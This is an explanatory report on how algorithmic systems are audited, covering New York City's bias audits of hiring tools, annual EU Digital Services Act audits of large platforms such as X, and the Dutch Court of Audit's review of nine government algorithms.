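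The employer then needs an independent auditor. The rule excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, so most audits that the rule counts as independent are contracted ones. Auditors need no licence, and the department says in its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that it keeps no list of approved auditors. One member of the public who commented on the draft rules warned that auditors also have commercial interests and might favour large clients.

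The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The department illustrates this with an invented tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit":

| Comparison | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Lowest impact ratio |
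|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men, 54.3% | Women, 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Race or ethnicity | Hispanic applicants, 64.2% | White applicants, 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Both combined | Hispanic men and Pacific Islander men, 75% | Asian women, 25% | 0.33 |

An auditor who compared only men and women would miss the largest gaps, but the groups that combine sex and race are small. Only 12 applicants are Asian women, and three of them score above the median. If a fourth did, their ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.44. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still report its size and rate.

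Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

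### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless to the employer, but if enough people applied, its impact ratios would be close to 1 and it would pass any reasonable fairness threshold. The required calculations also omit age and disability.

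Even for sex and race, comparing how many applicants score above the median can miss a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), recommend measuring gaps at every score level, so that the results reflect the cut-offs employers use.

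Cen and Alur note that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it, so the auditor and the client decide. Employers can also limit the data to certain years or regions if they disclose this.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on such an audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before.

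Suppose two employers use the same tool, each with its own settings:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Employer A selects far fewer women than men, and employer B far fewer men than women, but the two gaps cancel out when their data are pooled. Both employers contributed data, so both may post the pooled result. The summary must explain where the data came from but need not give separate figures for each employer, so a woman whom employer A rejected would find a perfect score on its website.

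Pooling employers' data can also create a gap in selection rates that no single employer has. Suppose one employer has mostly male applicants and selects 80% of all its applicants, while another has mostly female applicants and selects 20%. Within each company, men and women are selected at the same rate, but the pooled figures make the tool look heavily biased against women.

It makes sense to allow pooling because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit and a new user has none. But the rules also allow it for employers with enough data for their own audit, such as the employer with three years of data in one of the department's examples. The city could require these employers to post their own ratios next to the pooled ones.

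Published audits suggest that different employers use the same results. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all from the same auditor, DCI Consulting Group. They could not establish why the figures matched, but lawful pooling of data is a plausible explanation. In many audits, they could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the results.

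### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Few employers seem to have posted audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students at Cornell University search for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

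| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without job openings in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of these employers broke the law, but the figures can't show that. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer does not use an automated tool.
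- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the audit.
- It has an audit but is withholding it to reduce its legal risk.
- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where they are hard to find.

Only some of these would be breaches, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that visibly comply but can't calculate the compliance rate, because no outsider knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

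The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began. But Gerchick and colleagues, who searched until November 2024 and spent hundreds of hours on the work, found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Employers have a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues calculate that a violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published low ratio could help the plaintiff. Several auditors said clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then not posted the results. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

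### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But Gerchick and colleagues analysed a larger collection of 116 audits, published in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them.

The two results differ partly because one is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits. A full audit of a tool contains more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because the combined groups are often small. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing all men with all women.

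Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the lowest and highest possible selection rates for women are:

lowest rate = women selected ÷ (women who applied + *x*)

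highest rate = (women selected + *x*) ÷ (women who applied + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the reported ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.2.

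With this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Either way, a ratio just above 0.8 means little if the auditor doesn't know the sex or race of many applicants.

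Some audits did not use real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer lacks enough data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people. One vendor showed test data results on a dashboard where every result was green.

Basic details were often missing or wrong too. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer started using the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires it. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the city's formula. The law also requires a new audit every year, but they found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, but some replaced old reports with new ones at the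 same web address, which makes changes hard to trace.

### What auditors said about the work

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. Several blamed the definition of a covered tool, which software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow.

Auditors found the arithmetic easy but had trouble getting the data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and has no duty to share it. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the necessary data. Nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made access harder.

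Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible. The city forbids auditors to guess these details, but interviewees said guessing still happened, often based on names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. An impact ratio calculated from that assumption would not show whether the software was biased, even if the arithmetic were correct.

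The guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could, as one auditor put it, "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". That auditor said their own firm would never do so, but a reader of a published summary cannot check this, and an employer that wanted a flattering audit could look for a less scrupulous firm.

The interviewees also disagreed about what independence means. Some advised clients on fixing problems and saw no conflict with auditing the same clients. One said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought an auditor should only judge, and a few refused to call themselves auditors because they also gave advice. According to the interviews, some employers had another department do their early audits, which would make them internal audits labeled "independent."

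Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says in its summary of the interviews that the law "resoundingly failed" to build an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Auditors reported some benefits. One said the audits gave clients a single document about their AI system and made staff feel entitled to a say in its use. These are impressions from people who sell audits, and the study did not measure whether hiring changed.

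### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city did not choose or pay the reviewers, so the review was more independent than most audits of the hiring tools. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary.

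The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement.

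The difference suggests that the department had not looked closely. It didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available. The 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so all of them had posted something. The review therefore can't show how many employers posted nothing when they should have.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a reliable helpline would have limited use without routine inspections like those lenders face, because applicants rarely know whether the law covers the software that assessed them.

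In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and records, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

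But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt report that it may look into some of those violations. The refusals matter more than the promises because an employer that quietly decides the law does not apply to it still runs little risk of being checked, even if a better complaint system helps people who already suspect a breach.

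Enforcement has shown no public sign of change so far in 2026. DLA Piper predicted in January that employers might face more investigations and higher penalties. In late August, a legal briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's findings as the main development in New York. The briefing also describes Illinois amendments, in force since 1 January 2026, that prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of its use. An employer can therefore break the Illinois AI provisions because of its tool's results, while Local Law 144 allows New York employers to comply by publishing their results, even when those results are bad.

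## Annual audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires much broader audits than New York's law, under which auditors calculate a few ratios for one kind of software. Every year, the largest online platforms must pay outside auditors to check their compliance with dozens of duties, including rules for the algorithms that recommend posts, place adverts and decide what content to remove or restrict.

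These duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify and enforces the rules against them. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the qualifying services include those of American, Chinese and European companies, and that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms.

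### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the Act requires an audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the 19 reports from the first round of audits and explains the rules behind them. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with all its duties under one chapter of the Act, from risk assessment to advertising transparency, and with any voluntary codes it has joined. The platform must give the auditor access to the necessary data and premises.

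Auditors must have technical expertise and no conflicts of interest. They may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. They also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses the firm, so these are contracted audits.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor also gives an overall opinion. If that opinion is anything less than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to reply. It can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any other steps it is taking. It must also publish the audit report within three months, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

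### Reasonable assurance for an algorithm

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets out how auditors should work. They must reach "reasonable" assurance, which FTI Consulting, one of the audit firms, defines as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee".

Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of 300 moderation decisions and finds that the platform explained every one to the user. The auditor can be 95% confident that the platform left at most about 1% of its decisions unexplained. If it made two million decisions, up to about 20,000 could still be unexplained. Whether this is acceptable depends on the materiality threshold, which is how large an error must be to affect the auditor's conclusion. For a company's accounts, an auditor can express the threshold as a sum of money, but there is no obvious equivalent for a recommender system that fails to apply the settings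 of one user in a thousand.

The regulation also requires auditors to consider audit risk, the chance that they reach the wrong conclusion. Financial auditors often break this down as follows:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a service would break a rule if nobody took precautions. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks would miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. If the first two are 50% and 40%, there is a 20% chance that a breach occurs and the company misses it. An auditor who wants to keep audit risk, the chance of a breach that both miss, to 5% or less must then detect at least three out of four such breaches. If the company's checks are worse and control risk is 80%, the auditor must detect at least seven out of eight. Platform auditors have few past audits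 from which to estimate such figures, but they still have to test more when a company's controls are weaker.

Auditors can test either a platform's controls or the results. For example, users must be able to choose recommendations that don't rely on profiling (using their personal data to predict their interests). An auditor might test the controls by checking whether engineers have to confirm that this setting works before each release. The auditor could also create accounts, switch profiling off and see whether the feed still follows what each account has watched, which would test the results. The regulation covers experiments like this on algorithmic systems. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that no platform's controls over its recommender systems were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone.

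### FTI Consulting's audit of X

FTI audited the social network X between March and August 2024. The audit covered the year from 24 August 2023. Its team included former regulators, a forensic accountant and a data scientist who specialised in machine learning. The report, X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), has a separate chapter for each duty.

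Each chapter has a heading for the audit criteria and the materiality threshold. In the chapters on recommender systems, FTI uses this heading only to list the types of evidence it gathered, such as public web pages, internal documents, written statements and interviews. It gives no threshold, so the criterion is in effect the wording of the law.

| Duty | What FTI did | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
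| Explain the main parameters of the recommender systems in the terms and conditions | Compared public explanations with internal technical documents | Positive with comments |
| Say which criteria matter most, and why | Read the same kinds of documents and asked X for its analysis of the parameters | Negative |
| Let users choose between the available options | Compared internal documents with the options on screen | Positive |

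The first conclusion came with comments because X gave only examples of the parameters and put them on a separate page of rules. FTI did less testing for this duty than it had planned because the X staff it needed were unavailable. The second conclusion was negative because X did not state on the public pages which criteria mattered most and did not supply the analysis FTI had requested.

X ranks posts in two steps, which the report calls light and heavy ranking, and FTI recommended specific wording to explain each step to users. For light ranking, FTI said X should tell users that the most important factors are how much people engage with a post, how much the user has engaged with its author, and how credible the author is. For heavy ranking, the published report leaves most of the suggested wording blank.

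These checks could detect a missing explanation but could not verify that a published one was true. FTI compared documents with each other and with the interface, and its chapters on these duties describe no experiment on the ranking. An auditor could run one by changing a single input, such as how often a user has replied to an author, and measuring how far the author's posts move up or down.

FTI also treated missing evidence inconsistently. It counted missing evidence against X in the recommender case, but not when it assessed compliance with the ban on adverts that target people by sensitive data such as religion or health. X uses a list of terms that advertisers may not use for targeting, but it showed FTI only a small sample because it considered the list legally privileged. FTI could not test the process fully, yet it gave a positive conclusion and described its level of assurance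 as high.

FTI's overall opinion was negative, as required when a platform fails even one duty. X replied a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It had already repaired a faulty route to its contact forms. FTI had asked for this change on all EU-language versions, but X listed pages in only seven languages. X also promised to include the grounds for users' complaints in its next transparency report.

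X rejected other recommendations. FTI had found too little evidence that X enforced its rules objectively, and said that accounts with many followers appeared to get different treatment. X answered that context matters, because posts from these accounts can spread further and need faster moderation. This is a reason to review those posts sooner, but it doesn't address the concern that the outcome might differ.

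FTI had also recommended that X carry out a full risk assessment of each recommender system. X refused to act on any of FTI's recommendations about systemic risks, the Act's term for wider harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections and public health. X said the rules were unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating, might disagree with FTI (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*).

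### Opinions in the published rounds

KPMG's analysis gives the newest full count. KPMG also carries out these audits, so it has an interest in how they look. It counted these overall opinions in the reports published in 2024 and 2025:

| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| No opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 23 |

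Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only platform with a fully positive opinion. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, should have published reports in 2025 but had not by December.

The overall opinion reveals little, because a platform that fails one duty gets the same result as one that fails twenty. Conclusions on individual duties are more informative. Between the two rounds, the positive share rose from 72% to 79% and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. The trend varied by duty:

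| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining recommender systems and offering a version without profiling | 13–25%, depending on the rule | 0% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Handling reports of illegal content properly | 36% | 14% |
| Telling people what the platform decided about their report | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from officially approved organisations | 0% | 23% |

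Audit results for recommender systems look very good, and many platforms have published fuller explanations of how these systems work. But KPMG adds that many still say too little about how much weight each parameter has. X failed on this point in 2024, whereas auditors now tend to note the gap in a comment.

The overall shares also leave out cases in which auditors reached no conclusion, and such cases are common for the most important duties. On the duty to assess systemic risks, auditors reached no conclusion for 18% of platforms in 2025 and a fully positive conclusion for only 32%.

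X's results show why the trend is hard to interpret. In 2025 its new auditor, BDO, reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty, but still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same situation by giving no overall opinion. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any platform in 2025. This may partly reflect how KPMG counted, since Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the Act and KPMG applied each judgement to every duty in the article.

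*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that some companies had yet to publish their third-round reports by 1 December. Generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' risk assessments, whereas in 2025 most platforms treated it as an emerging threat. X discussed fake intimate images mainly as a danger from AI tools elsewhere, although the Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced them.

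### Who writes the criteria

The Act requires platforms to explain their "main parameters" but doesn't say in how much detail. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, found that platforms define the term differently. TikTok took it to mean "broad categories of signals", while Snap took it to mean the primary factors that determine the output. Google and X left it undefined. A platform that has to describe only broad categories can pass an audit without telling users what affects their feed most.

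Companies also influence the criteria in other ways. Under the Commission's regulation, platforms give auditors the benchmarks that the platforms use to judge their own compliance. The first report on YouTube, published by Google, opens with management's list of the duties it believes it has met. In its audit of X, BDO (2025) let the company determine which duties applied. Auditors can disagree with any of this, but they start from the company's position.

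*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) predicted the problem before the first reports came out. The paper argues that the Act lays the foundations of a new auditing industry but leaves auditors to work out most of the benchmarks with the companies that hire them. If one auditing firm's benchmarks are easier to meet, platforms have a reason to choose that firm, so firms that want the work have a reason not to be the strictest, even if no individual auditor acts in bad faith. The paper also discusses the UK's Online Safety Act, which provides for outside reports by a "skilled person" to help the regulator, Ofcom, investigate possible breaches.

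Large accounting firms have done most of the audits so far. Albert found that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19. These firms are used to checking big companies' procedures and records, but have less experience studying how algorithms affect users. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked compliance with the rule that platforms must let influencers label paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although some auditors had tested much more thoroughly than others.

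Auditors reply that the law is vague. KPMG says the rules on systemic risk leave so much to interpretation that auditors need more guidance. The complaint is fair, and the Commission partly answered it in July 2025 by publishing guidelines on protecting children. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines. Auditors can also be firm with companies. For the second year in a row, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, rejecting the company's argument that age checks across the whole site would drive people to less safe sites.

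### Paperwork and harm to society

Albert's main criticism is that auditors check whether a platform has a process for managing risk, not whether the process works. Before platforms launch a new feature that is likely to have a critical effect, they must assess its risks. In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer policies on when to do these assessments. None of them said whether a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide how much risk is too much.

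One argument for checking processes is that an auditor can't read millions of moderation decisions. Zornetta cites the comparison with financial auditors, who examine a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious payments instead of reviewing every payment. Checking processes works well for duties with a clear outcome, such as telling people what happened to their complaint, because the auditor can check a sample, but it works badly for judging whether a recommender system harms teenagers, which requires measuring what teenagers see and how it affects them.

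### When the Commission is already investigating

The European Contact Group, an association of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises its members to withhold their conclusion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating the duty being audited. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on systemic risk for this reason. The group reasons that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

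An open investigation is a weak reason for an auditor to withhold a conclusion, because the auditor can state what evidence the conclusion rests on, and later investigation could uncover more evidence after any audit. FTI stated its evidence when it audited X, and it was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

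Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X moved from the harshest auditor to one that predictably withheld conclusions on the most contested duties. X was entitled to switch, and other EU rules require companies to change auditors from time to time, but nobody outside the company can be sure why it did. Albert writes that the Commission has not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions as X's new auditor did.

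For a few matters, it is possible to compare the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's actions:

| Platform and matter | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X, public archive of adverts | FTI, 2024: contains the required information | Fined X in December 2025, partly over the archive |
| X, systemic risk | FTI, 2024: negative on several points; BDO, 2025: no conclusion | Still investigating in December 2025 |
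| AliExpress | KPMG, 2024: no opinion on systemic risk | Fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods |
| TikTok, systemic risk | 2024: no opinion | Still investigating the design of its algorithms when it settled a separate case on advertising |

FTI's audit and the Commission's decision conflict most clearly over X's advert archive. FTI found that X complied with the duty to keep the archive and include the required details. It noted that the archive might be impractical to use, but treated this as room for improvement and suggested better search tools. The Commission found a breach because the archive lacked essential data and put barriers in the way of users, and it fined X €120 million, partly for this reason. The investigation began in December 2023, during the year FTI audited, although the archive may have changed before the decision.

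The audit and the Commission's investigation of X overlapped more on recommender systems. FTI issued its negative conclusions on X in August 2024. EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under digital services act* (2025) reports that the Commission added three technical measures on the recommender system to its investigation in January 2025. There is no public evidence that the audit prompted this step. The Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, and audits can at most provide background.

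The Commission has more power than an auditor but is much slower. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information by January 2026, which had led to 15 investigations. Only three of these had ended, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with the fine against X. Yearly audits cover every large platform and every duty, including many that the Commission has no time to investigate. This is a good reason to keep them, but they are least useful for duties under investigation, on which auditors tend not to give an opinion.

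The rules may change. The European Commission has asked for public comments as part of a wider evaluation of the Act (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). It could settle one of the main disputes without new legislation by telling auditors whether it expects them to reach a conclusion on duties it is already investigating.

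## The Dutch national auditor's review of government algorithms

Dutch government agencies cannot choose their auditor when the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) decides to examine their algorithms, whereas large platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them under EU law. The Court is a supreme audit institution, meaning a national auditor of public spending, not a court of law. Its *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) describes it as an independent High Council of State with special audit powers. The Court checks ministries' annual reports and whether policies achieve their aims.

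The Netherlands Court of Audit is publicly funded, and the law requires it to judge the ministries' accounts every year. It presents the results to parliament in May and can lodge formal objections, as it did at two ministries in 2025, according to its report *Serious problems implementing government policy at 3 ministries* (2025). Its algorithm audits are therefore independent. But the Court cannot fine an agency or order it to switch off a system, so its influence depends on ministers and parliament.

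### The childcare benefits scandal

Algorithms became a political issue in the Netherlands because of a scandal over childcare benefits. In 2019 it emerged that the tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud. The authority penalised families on suspicion alone and pushed tens of thousands into poverty, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). Many of the families had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities.

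From 2013 to 2020, the model selected benefit applications for staff to check by hand. It used nationality as an input, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. Amnesty International, quoted by DutchNews.nl (2021), said the victims had "no effective remedies". Parliament called on the government to stop using discriminatory algorithms.

### The audit framework

The government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one in consultation with many government organisations. It published the framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), which also found that the government took privacy seriously but paid little attention to ethics.

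The framework has five parts. It does not assign professions to them, but the questions indicate what knowledge each part needs:

| Part | Examples of what auditors ask | Who could answer or check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Does the algorithm have a clear goal? Who is responsible for it? What has the agency agreed with suppliers? | Managers, lawyers, procurement staff |
| Model and data | Do the data represent the people affected? Has anyone checked for bias? | Data scientists, statisticians, policy specialists |
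| Privacy | Has the agency assessed the privacy risks? Does it collect only the data it needs? | Data protection officers, privacy lawyers |
| IT controls | Who can change the code? Does the agency log changes and keep backups? | IT auditors, security specialists |
| Ethics | Can a person review the decisions? Can the agency explain them? | Ethicists, caseworkers, people affected |

The Court links many of its questions to four ethical principles (human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness, and transparency) rather than asking about ethics separately. For example, it treats whether users helped to design the algorithm as partly a matter of fairness.

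### Nine algorithms

In 2022 the Court used the framework to audit nine algorithms. It chose ones that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed most likely to have problems. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and techniques. The full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), points out that the results therefore can't show how common problems are across the government.

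The auditors used documents and interviews to rate each of an agency's safeguards as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or other measures reduced it. At least two auditors assessed each algorithm, and the whole team then reviewed the results. Agencies could comment and send more evidence. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any key point.

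| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing agency (CBR) | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses requests for COVID-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
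| Benefits department of the tax administration | Assesses requests for rent benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several parts |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several parts |
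| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several parts |

None of the six organisations that failed could tell whether only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The passport office had outsourced its software without clear agreements and didn't know which features of a photograph the software used. It could not rule out that the software rejected people of some nationalities more often.

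Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and they often lacked the expertise to do so. Some relied on error messages to detect failures. If 10,000 applications go in and 9,990 decisions come out without an error message, ten people may never get an answer. The Court therefore wants agencies to compare what goes into an algorithm with what comes out.

The auditors could inspect most of the models, but they mainly judged the agencies' safeguards and did not measure bias themselves. A missing bias check is a serious weakness, but it does not prove that the algorithm discriminated.

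### A pass: medical fitness to drive

According to *Driving fitness assessment support*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, CBR's algorithm compares a driver's health declaration or medical report with the official fitness rules and determines whether to refer the driver for further examination. The algorithm is a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to an outcome. It can approve straightforward cases automatically, and staff handle the rest.

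CBR had assessed the privacy risks and controlled who could use or change the algorithm. The algorithm didn't use nationality or similar information, and CBR's public privacy policy explained how particular algorithms used people's data. Applicants got an explanation of the decision and could object to it.

A decision tree is easier to control than a model that learns from data, and all three algorithms that passed were technically simple. The pass shows that CBR had taken reasonable precautions, but not how often the algorithm refers healthy drivers or misses unfit ones. The government's published response includes replies only from the organisations that failed, so it contains none from CBR.

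### A fail: predicting crime

The police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) divided an area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the system counted recent incidents of a particular crime in and around each square, and known suspects living nearby. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, then used these counts to predict the chance of another incident. Officers saw the riskiest squares on a map.

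The auditors found that the police did not check CAS for bias and had done no privacy impact assessment. The police had also collected nationality data they did not need, although CAS did not use it in its calculations.

Bias can enter such a system through past policing. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of drug dealing, but the police patrol one more heavily and record twice as many incidents there. The system would rate that neighbourhood as riskier. If the police then sent more patrols there, they would record more incidents, which would seem to confirm the prediction.

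The police rejected the audit's approach. In a reply published in the interior ministry's (Ministerie van BZK) *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), they argued that CAS was low-risk because it made predictions about areas, not individuals, and that the Netherlands Court of Audit had applied general privacy law instead of the law on police data. They saw no reason to stop using CAS. The Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the response of the police and the migration directorate "particularly worrying".

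The justice minister mostly defended the police in answers to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022). The Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as effective, and the minister said most of the remaining problems were poor record-keeping. The minister also argued that CAS relied mainly on crimes reported by the public, which limited the effect of any police bias. But the minister could not rule out indirect discrimination and asked the police to check for bias again.

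The argument about public reports is only partly convincing. According to the register, CAS also counted known suspects, and who becomes a suspect depends partly on whom the police investigate. Until the end of 2022, CAS also used neighbourhood statistics on income and household composition, which can act as proxies for ethnicity.

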